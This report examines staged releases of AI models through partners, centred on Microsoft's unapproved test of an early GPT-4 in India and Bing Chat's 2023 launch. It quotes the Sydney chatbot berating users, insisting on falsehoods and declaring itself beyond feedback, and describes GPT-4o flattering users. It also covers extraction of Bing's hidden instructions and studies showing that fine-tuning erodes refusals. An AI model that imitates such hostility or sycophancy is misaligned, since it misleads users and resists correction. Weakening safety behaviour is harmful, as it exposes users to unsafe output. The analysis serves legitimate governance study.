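# Releasing a frontier AI model first to a partner company and regional test markets: risks and norms

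## What it means to release a model in stages through a partner

In a staged deployment, a company releases an AI model to successively larger groups of people and decides before each step whether to proceed. Sometimes the first group is another company's users. For example, the developer that trained the model might license it to a partner, which builds a chatbot on it and opens it to the public in one country. A few weeks later, some users complain that the chatbot turns abusive in long conversations, which neither company had planned for. The partner has the complaints, but the developer may not know they exist. Microsoft's test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India and Indonesia, before the launch of Bing Chat in February 2023, roughly followed this pattern.

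What either company can do about such a fault depends mostly on which part of the product causes it and on what the partner received at the handover, when the partner becomes able to use or change the model. With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the partner sends it requests. Alternatively, the partner receives a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

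### How a model becomes a product

Training starts with a base model, which only continues text. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-2, simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A base model makes a poor assistant because it has no settled habit of answering or refusing questions.

Post-training supplies those habits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each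 one shapes the model's behaviour.

The remaining layers control how the model is used without changing its weights. Filters check the user's prompts and the model's replies. Microsoft's filter for its cloud customers runs both through separate classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, and the product may also fetch documents for the model to draw on. The interface sets what a user can type, how long a reply can be and which warnings appear. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, its guidance for companies that build on OpenAI's models, adds "positioning", or what the company tells people about the product's abilities and limits.

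Control over the layers divides roughly like this:

| Layer | Who can change it under hosted access | Who can change it with a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Partner, by further training |
| Post-training | Developer, and the partner where the developer offers fine-tuning | Partner |
| Filters | Whoever runs the servers; the partner can add its own | Partner |
| System prompt | Partner, beneath any instructions from the developer | Partner |
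| Interface and positioning | Partner | Partner |

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains why the two columns differ. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, change the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. With a local copy, the developer cannot directly monitor use, and the holder can retrain the model until the safety behaviour is gone. A partner that retrains the model becomes what *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls a "downstream developer", and may have partly caused any fault that appears afterwards. Under hosted access, the partner may not have final control even over the system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an order of precedence in which the developer's instructions come first, then those of the company deploying the model, then the user's.

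A company can usually change an outer layer of a product, such as the system prompt, faster than it can repair an inner one, such as the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the damage. To fix the problem fully, it began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI controlled both layers. In a partnership, the partner would typically change the system prompt, but replacing the model might require the developer, who would first have to learn of the problem.

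Some faults should be fixed in the model rather than in the partner's layers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, where fixing the model is more reliable than adding overlapping safeguards to every product built on it. But the developer may know little about how people use those products. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in such a supply chain fully understands how the whole system works.

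*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable for its failures, and that a partner should not be responsible for layers it cannot control just because it is named as owner of the finished product. This seems fair, but it is harder to apply when two layers produce a fault together, for example when a partner's system prompt brings out a tendency that the developer's post-training left in the model.

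### Four ways to limit a first stage

A company can limit the first stage of a release by organisation, country, share of users or feature, or by a combination of these. The choice determines what kind of evidence the company gets.

A limited preview admits only organisations that the developer or a government has approved. GPT-5.6, for example, went first to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026, according to Reuters in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026). Such organisations can run expert tests while the model is closed to everyone else, but they don't represent the public well. An invited security team has the expertise and a specific task, and its members will probably not spend two hours at night talking to the chatbot about a divorce. Invited testers also have a reason to hold back criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation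 Models* (2021), a Stanford report, noted that people who publish unflattering outputs may expect to lose their early access, and suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets in. Restrictions on access can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

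A test market gives the public in one country the product before others get it, so the company can see how ordinary people use it without being briefed. Some of what the company learns applies only to that country. Solaiman points out that religion, culture and personal belief all influence what counts as an appropriate output, and that local law may restrict content which some cultures do not regard as unsafe. A month with few problems in one country is therefore weak evidence about the next. It may not be strong evidence about the first country either, because some people there may be unable to use the product even though it is open to them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable the system is for them. A chatbot that is open to a whole country but works poorly in its main language may collect far fewer conversations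 than the size of the population suggests.

Limiting a release by share of users means giving the new version to, say, one user in a hundred. Software engineers call one form of this a canary release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version in which exposure rises gradually and a spike in a warning measure triggers a return to the old version. If the company picks the users at random, they resemble its whole user base, unlike the people in a test market, and the company can compare them with everyone still on the old version.

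This comparison can miss problems that the company did not think to measure. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran a small test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The people in the test seemed to like the new version because it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. A bigger sample would not have helped much, since the measures favoured the flattery that turned out to be the fault.

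The last option is to hold back part of the product. Microsoft suggests limits on the length of inputs and outputs, and on automatic posting to social media. Shevlane describes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that answers only mathematics questions, because its prompt includes an example in which it declines to discuss an election. Restrictions like these reduce what can go wrong during the test, but they also prevent the company from observing those problems. A pilot that ends each conversation after five turns produces no information about how the model behaves at the fiftieth, so lifting the cap in effect starts another first stage.

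### Where the idea came from

GPT-2 is the usual reference point for staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version because it was concerned about malicious uses. It published a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. MIT Technology Review reported that year that OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release" only in May. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. While the public had only the smaller versions, four research organisations studied the full model. Irene Solaiman and colleagues explained in a technical report that gaps between releases leave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grow.

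Staging was meant to buy time, evidence and a chance to stop, and GPT-2 delivered these unevenly.

According to the Stanford report on foundation models, OpenAI hoped to use the time gained by staging GPT-2's release to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models. Solaiman estimates that this sort of research takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. But a developer can only delay its own model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models.

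The evidence of risk was real but modest. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the scores rose with model size from 6.07 out of 10 to 6.72 and then 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse, but added that it could not be aware of all threats. The public had also only had the weaker versions, so nine months without visible misuse may not show how the full model would be used.

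OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest one. But it could not withdraw the versions it had already released, because people had downloaded the weights.

Partly for this reason, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as an example of "structured access", the approach he later defined. Under structured access, users get the model as a tool, without the information needed to build a modified copy. The developer limits how they can use it and prevents them from removing those limits. His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. Approved users reached it through an interface, and outside companies could build applications on it if OpenAI agreed, an arrangement close to a partner release. The obvious criticism is that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane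 accepts that it does when nothing else constrains the developer, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

Staging has since come somewhat closer to being an official norm. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A developer might begin with vetted users and widen access gradually as monitoring results come in. In a recent case, restricted access worked as its supporters hope. During limited internal use of a long-running model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw failures that the pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, made fixes, and then restored limited access. This was presumably easier because everyone involved worked for the same company.

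### Three questions to ask of any case

OpenAI designed GPT-2's stages mainly around misuse by strangers. Releasing a model through a partner adds a concern about how the model itself behaves towards ordinary customers, and it involves a second company with its own staff and deadlines. Anyone judging such a release should ask who approved it, who would learn of a fault, and who could stop it. One company may fill all three roles when it releases a model alone, but a partnership can split them, and the developer and the partner may each assume that the other is responsible.

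Approval covers at least two decisions, one about the model and one about the product. A developer can approve a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, without seeing the system prompt the partner will use with it. It also matters which kinds of objection can block the release. Before the GPT-4o update, expert testers could voice doubts, but good user data outweighed them. OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

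Whether a model's developer learns of a fault depends on where reports go. Microsoft advises companies that build on OpenAI's models to set up feedback channels and to collect telemetry, the automatic records of how people use a product. The advice is sensible, but it leaves this information with the partner and includes no step for telling the developer. A developer that runs the servers could look at the traffic itself, if the contract and privacy law allow it, but one that does not must rely on the partner and news reports.

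Stopping a staged release can mean declining to widen the test, switching off a feature, taking the product down, or withdrawing the model. The partner can usually do the first three on its own, and Microsoft tells companies to have a rollback plan ready before they launch. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it the same day by cutting off access, but one that has given the partner a copy of the weights can only ask the partner to stop or point to a clause in their agreement.

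## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India and Indonesia

Microsoft tested chatbots on the public in India for about two years before it launched Bing Chat, an assistant built into its search engine, in February 2023. According to former OpenAI staff, Microsoft put an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into that test in 2022 without the approval the two companies had agreed to require. In November 2022 a user in India complained of abusive replies, and nobody at Microsoft seems to have acted on the complaint. Within days of the launch, users elsewhere were publishing very similar conversations. The order of these events is fairly well documented, but it is less certain which model wrote the abusive replies in India, partly because Microsoft has changed its account.

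### Two years of tests on earlier models

Microsoft had been trying to bring a chatbot to Bing since about 2017, according to a summary of the company's own history of the project by the technology news site Winaero. It later tested one in India under the code name Sydney. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said the testing began in late 2020, while *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (Warren, 2023) traced Sydney's first appearance to 2021. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, later wrote on Twitter that the test markets were "mostly India and Indonesia".

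Parakhin said that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, from a line of language models that Microsoft developed with the chip company Nvidia, rather than on an OpenAI model. He said that the team reached the 2023 product through "gradual iterations". Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president for search and AI, wrote that OpenAI shared its next-generation model, which became GPT-4, in summer 2022, and that seeing it led Microsoft to explore building it into Bing.

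Microsoft (2023) wrote in its description of the new Bing that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March 2023, developing its own capabilities and techniques to use with it. By November 2022, Microsoft had probably been working with the model for several months, and it could try the model in a public test already running in India. Neither statement gives the date when Microsoft first used GPT-4 in that test.

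### The complaint of 23 November 2022

A week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about an argument with the chatbot, Sydney. The post was titled "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the argument began when Gupta compared Sydney with a robot called Sophia. The chatbot's replies turned rude, and Gupta threatened to report them. It answered that this was useless: "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied that the user was "either delusional or paranoid". In another reply, quoted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023), it declared itself "beyond your feedback".

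Semafor reported that a customer service representative wrote back, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," and asked whether it concerned Bing. Microsoft had not publicised the test, so the representative may never have heard of Sydney.

Others joined the thread over the following weeks. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user answered that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused them of spreading disinformation. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that it also dismissed Musk's own tweet about the purchase as a hoax. A second user, who reported access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted a string of insults from the chatbot that ended, "You are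 human, and I am bot." One contributor wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could authenticate the transcripts, and a user could in principle have edited them. But the posts went up more than two months before the same behaviour became widely known, so a hoaxer would have had nothing to copy. Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about the exchange with Gupta. The forum has since gone offline, though Willison notes that an archived copy survives.

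The thread describes what the fault looked like and roughly how to trigger it, which is enough for an engineer to try to reproduce it. It can't show how common such replies were, because only a handful of people posted in it and Microsoft has not said how many people used the chatbot in India and Indonesia.

### The launch and the first ten days

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further. OpenAI reportedly said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023), which summarises the report. The sources were anonymous and spoke after the launch had gone badly, when people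 at OpenAI had some reason to recall having been cautious. Microsoft, in turn, complained that OpenAI had given it only a few weeks' notice before starting the public test of ChatGPT.

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced the new Bing and began admitting people from a waiting list. It called this stage a "limited preview", although it admitted individual members of the public rather than approved organisations. Microsoft later wrote that before the preview it had worked with OpenAI on red teaming the model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, and that a team of experts had then red teamed the finished application over many rounds. Other testers had looked for problems that might come up in ordinary, well-meant use.

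Some problems were visible immediately. Deccan Herald cited the launch demonstration, in which a presenter asked Bing to analyse the clothing company Gap's financial results, as an example of unreliable answers. The chatbot's hostility became widely known a few days later. Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, and it replied, in effect, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and insisted that his marriage was unhappy.

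About a week after the launch, Microsoft published its first figures in *The new Bing & Edge*. The company reported that it was testing with selected people in more than 169 countries, and that 71% of the feedback on AI-written answers was a thumbs up. It also said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft intended. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft attributed the problem to long sessions confusing the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes echoing the user's tone. It said most readers would not run into the problem.

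That was probably true, and it is also why the 71% approval rate is almost no evidence about the fault. The figure covers answers in general, and Parakhin said that most sessions lasted one to three turns (a turn is one user message and the reply). If one rated session in a hundred ran long, and every one of those ended in abuse and a thumbs down, the approval rate would fall by less than one percentage point. Bing's users disliked the fault, unlike the users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, but too few of them had encountered it to affect the rating much.

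*Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) described both companies as racing to reassure the public by 18 February. By then, Microsoft had limited users to five turns per session and 50 messages a day. Parakhin called a cap on conversation length "not the best way—just the fastest". Bing also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings or Sydney.

Many users disliked the limits. In a Twitter poll with 64 votes, 94% wanted a looser limit than five or six turns. Parakhin noted how few had voted but thought the sentiment was clear. Microsoft relaxed the cap in steps and eventually allowed 30 turns per session. It had contained the fault about ten days after the launch, but by Dixit's account it took several months of work before people could hold long conversations with Bing without unexpected outbursts.

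### What Microsoft said about the earlier complaints

Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could have revealed the hostile conversations. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president in charge of consumer marketing, had told Axios more generally that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites Mehdi's remark as an example of companies testing unfinished products on their customers.

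Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI issues.

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the forum thread on 20 February. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and a frequent critic of the industry, wrote that he had first thought it was a hoax but then concluded it was real. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. His claim of "literally zero" was not necessarily a lie. If the team counted only the ratings and comments that users left inside the chatbot, it would have missed posts on a support forum. But it was a strong claim to make about two large countries, and at least one Microsoft employee had read a complaint and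 replied to it.

Microsoft was more careful in its official statement. Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", and that what Microsoft learned in India had helped inform the new Bing. The version that Al-Sibai received dated the start of testing to "more than a year ago" and did not mention India.

This is hard to reconcile with what Parakhin had said. Either Microsoft knew about conversations like Gupta's when it launched the new Bing, or it learned other things from its test in India and missed the problem that mattered most in February.

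### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before their public release. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies established its processes in 2021 because they expected to need a review focused on safety and alignment well before any law required one. They also agreed that a model reaching certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, must go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include a partner's product such as Bing.

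For each review, staff document the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. The evidence can include adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also covers "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but did not say when. After the board finishes, Microsoft runs its own review of the model inside the product, where the company can add further safeguards and test whether they work.

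The two companies thus approved the model together, and Microsoft alone approved the product. Both reviews could miss a chatbot that turns abusive after 15 questions, because this behaviour depends on both the model and what Microsoft built around it. If the board looked mainly for dangerous capabilities, it might not have tested long, argumentative conversations.

On a plain reading of the rule, a public test of GPT-4 in India needed the board's approval first. GPT-4 was capable enough to trigger a review, since it later received one, and offering it to the public through Bing in any country looks like a downstream deployment. Microsoft could argue that a small experiment, in which some users receive replies from a new model for a few weeks, is not a release. The rule may also have read differently in 2022, since Microsoft's description of it dates from about a year later.

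### The reports of a missing approval

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, alleged in the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

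Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor is odd because Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. Perhaps the companies had a review process before they had a board of that name.

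Microsoft's denial affected coverage of the allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied the only specific one Kokotajlo had made. Microsoft later changed its position, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had "initially denied that this secret testing occurred, before reversing course". They stated as fact that GPT-4 ran in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, but their letter cites the New York Times, so it is not an independent source.

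In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. It said that OpenAI's directors had not known about the test either. According to a summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Windows Central, reporting on the same extract, called the test a major breach of confidence.

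These episodes are part of the background to November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid" with them. He returned within days. How much the India test contributed to the dismissal is hard to say. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi considers Hagey's account by far the most complete and argues that the dismissal was not really about AI safety. If so, the test probably mattered to the directors less because of any danger in the model than because it was another thing Altman had not told them about.

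Some of those involved repeated parts of the story in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but was concerned about the precedent. She said the company would need safety processes that it could rely on people to follow as the technology grew more powerful. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of OpenAI's commercial arm, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

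Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described what seems to be a separate incident. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she said no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

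These people allege that the test began before the board had examined GPT-4. None of them alleges that the board examined the model and refused permission. Starting the test before the board's review would be a failure of procedure even if the board would have approved it.

### Which model ran in India

The accounts of the model differ more than the accounts of the approval do:

| Date | Who | Model in the tests | Kind of evidence |
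|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Parakhin | Turing-Megatron at first, with gradual changes up to the OpenAI model used at launch | Executive's tweets |
| February 2023 | Roulston | "Earlier models" | Company statement |
| June 2024 | Shaw | No OpenAI model | Company statement, later reversed |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo | GPT-4, as some OpenAI staff believed | Former employee, partly second-hand |
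| March 2025 | Hagey | Unreleased GPT-4 | Insiders' accounts |
| May 2026 | Campbell | A version of GPT-4 | Testimony at trial |

According to a court report on the site Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that the model launched in India without review was GPT-4 Turbo, and that Altman had wrongly said the legal department had given permission. This conflicts with the other accounts, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo only in November 2023, a year after Gupta's complaint. The detail about the lawyers also matches Murati's story. Most likely the report combines two incidents, or else there was a later launch in India that other accounts leave out.

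There is now fairly strong evidence that Microsoft tested some version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, before the board had approved it. Insiders told Hagey that it did, Campbell said so in court, and Microsoft no longer denies it. Roulston's phrase "earlier models" was arguably compatible with this, because an early checkpoint of GPT-4 is earlier than the one Microsoft launched. But the phrase would have been misleading, since few readers in February 2023 would have guessed that it could include GPT-4. If Microsoft's reversal was right, Shaw's statement was wrong.

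None of these accounts establishes that GPT-4 wrote the replies to Gupta, or even that it had reached Indian users by 23 November. Microsoft may also have been running more than one model in India at the same time. It may have given the new version to only some users, and Parakhin said the launched product fell back on a cheaper model as often as possible to save capacity. Gupta and the December user may therefore have been talking to different systems.

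The style of the replies is weak evidence for GPT-4. Willison thought that the November thread showed all the misbehaviour that came to light in February, including the arguing and the insistence on obvious falsehoods. But an older model could have replied in the same way if Microsoft had trained or instructed it to play the same character. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour also suggests that GPT-4 was misbehaving in India before the wider release, although he did not mention Gupta's post. An early GPT-4 seems more likely to have written the replies, but this is an inference from timing and tone, and Microsoft's server records could presumably disprove it.

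Which model wrote the replies affects how to judge the test. If it was GPT-4, the test market exposed the fault 11 weeks before the launch, and Microsoft failed to notice. If it was an older model, the complaint was a weaker warning, since Microsoft could reasonably have hoped that a much better model would also behave better. In that case, the unapproved test of GPT-4 may have led to no public complaints, which would suggest that this kind of test is limited in what it can find.

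### Where a different decision could have exposed the fault

Microsoft's first chance to alert OpenAI came before it put GPT-4 in front of Indian users. If it had gone to the safety board, somebody at OpenAI would have known about the public test and could have asked to see the results. The review might well have missed the model's hostility, since the red teaming before the February launch either missed or underrated it. It would have helped mainly by giving OpenAI a reason to watch for complaints. OpenAI knew the model best and by early 2023 was worried about bizarre replies in general, but a transcript of an actual one from India would have been a more persuasive warning than that general concern.

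Microsoft had 76 days between Gupta's post and the launch to try to reproduce the behaviour, and the thread practically contained instructions. A tester could have compared Sydney with a rival, disagreed with it for 20 minutes, threatened to report it and seen how it responded. The support agent would have needed somewhere to send a complaint about a product she did not recognise, which is a general problem in complaint handling, but Microsoft would not have needed new technology or a larger test.

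Microsoft could also have found the fault without Gupta by reading the longest conversations in its own records, assuming it kept them. Parakhin wrote in February that "we only uncovered recently" the drift in long conversations, and he gave as context that most sessions were very short. A team that studied only typical sessions could miss how Bing behaved when users argued with it for long enough. Microsoft had particular reason to look for this, because users had done something similar to its chatbot Tay in 2016, provoking it into racist and sexist posts, and the company had taken it off Twitter in less than a day. Scott described that episode as a catalyst for the company's later work on safety.

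Microsoft had another chance to act when OpenAI warned it in early 2023. It could have postponed the launch and asked a few hundred people to hold long and difficult conversations with the near-final version. It could instead have launched with the five-turn cap already in place, which would have spared users the abuse but only postponed discovery of the problem. A two-month delay would have been hard to accept inside the company, because ChatGPT had been out since November and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to use the new Bing to challenge Google in search. The harm that followed was also fairly mild, mostly unpleasant conversations and embarrassing press.

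If Kokotajlo's account is accurate, the safety board had the clearest opportunity to act. It would have known before the wider release that Microsoft had skipped the approval and that Bing was behaving strangely in India. Both companies took part in the board, so either could have asked before 7 February for the transcripts and for someone to reproduce them. Kokotajlo was partly repeating what colleagues had told him, and it remains unclear what the board knew or when.

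## Choosing what to hand over

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 could not have shown how Bing Chat would behave, because Microsoft combined an early version of the model with its own instructions and a live search engine. Any partner's product will differ somewhat from the model the developer tested. What the developer hands over largely determines how much the product differs and how well each company can notice and repair faults.

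### Four forms of handover

Hosted access to a finished assistant gives the partner the least control. The developer has done all the post-training, and the partner can change only the layers outside the model. Both companies can usually see the conversations, unless the contract or the server design prevents the developer from seeing them. Only the developer can update the model, so it can fix a fault for all its partners at once. It can also introduce one, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's users when it updated GPT-4o. A partner can guard against this by staying on a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one. Either company can end the service.

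Hosted fine-tuning lets the partner train the model further on its own examples, such as past conversations with customers, while the developer keeps the weights on its servers. The developer can inspect the training data and withdraw the tuned model, but has probably not tested it. If the developer fixes a fault in the original model, the tuned version doesn't get the fix until the partner repeats its training.

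A developer can also hand over a base model or an early checkpoint and leave most of the post-training to the partner. The partner gets the model months sooner, and the developer can keep its post-training data private. The partner then decides what the assistant refuses and how it responds when a user insults it. If the developer sends a later checkpoint, the partner has to redo its training on it. Who sees the conversations and who can switch the model off depend on whose servers it runs on.

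A partner that has a copy of the weights controls all of this and can decline any update. A copy of a finished assistant may still behave better at first than an early checkpoint on the developer's own servers, because its post-training is already done.

A developer can also give a partner the weights of an unfinished model, and Microsoft may have received GPT-4 this way. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that a few Microsoft teams had access to the weights of OpenAI's models, while most of the company's staff had to treat the models like any outside supplier's.

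| What the partner receives | Who can see conversations | Who can change behaviour | Who can update the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a finished assistant | Partner, and usually the developer | Developer; partner through the system prompt and filters | Developer | Either |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Partner, and usually the developer | Both | Developer, but the partner must then retrain | Either |
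| Base model or early checkpoint | Partner; developer if it runs the servers | Mostly the partner | Developer can supply a new checkpoint; partner must then retrain | Partner; developer if it runs the servers |
| Copy of the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |

Hosted access to a finished assistant seems the sensible default for a first public stage, because the developer can still see a fault and undo it. There are fair reasons to give a partner more than this. A hospital's privacy rules may forbid it to send patients' messages to another company, and a partner that competes with the developer may not want the developer to read its customers' conversations. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, sometimes pitched to the same customers, according to the Journal. But if the developer cannot check the product in use, the partner has to do more of the testing.

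### Why the developer's test results may not hold

A safety test measures a model under particular conditions. The tester chooses a system prompt or uses none, often asks one question at a time, and may give the model no live search results. The partner then changes most of these conditions.

Even a new system prompt matters, though it may help less than partners hope. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which covers a range of models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reports that system prompts affect roughly how ready a model is to refuse in general (response bias) more than how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). A stricter system prompt may therefore make a model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. A partner that tested only harmful requests would see an improvement and miss the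 harmless ones the model now refuses.

Search adds text to the model's input that neither company has read and that can change by the hour. Tools let a model act on its mistakes, for example by sending an email, so an error that was harmless in the developer's test may do damage in the product.

Conversations with customers may also run longer than the test did. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, uses three-turn conversations. Bing's problems tended to start at around 15 questions, so even a multi-turn test like this would have ended too early to catch them.

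### What further training does to safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used collections of general questions and answers. Each collection had 14,624 examples and left out questions about safety. The researchers trained for five passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and ran every experiment with five different random seeds. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe instructions and used another model to judge whether the checkpoint complied. In every case the tuned models complied with substantially more of the instructions than the originals did.

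Chance also affected the size of the increase. After four passes through one collection, a tuned Llama model might comply with 73% or 82% of the instructions, depending on the random seed. A partner that tunes a model once and tests it once could get a lucky result.

Fraser and colleagues also tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage. Most of the weakening therefore seems to come from new content rather than from the training process itself. Developers that offer hosted fine-tuning would not catch this problem by screening a partner's data for harmful examples.

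*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes another experiment, which is closer to what a partner might do. Researchers tuned open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. On average, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of unsafe requests before tuning and less than 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details.

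Larger models do not necessarily lose less safety when fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

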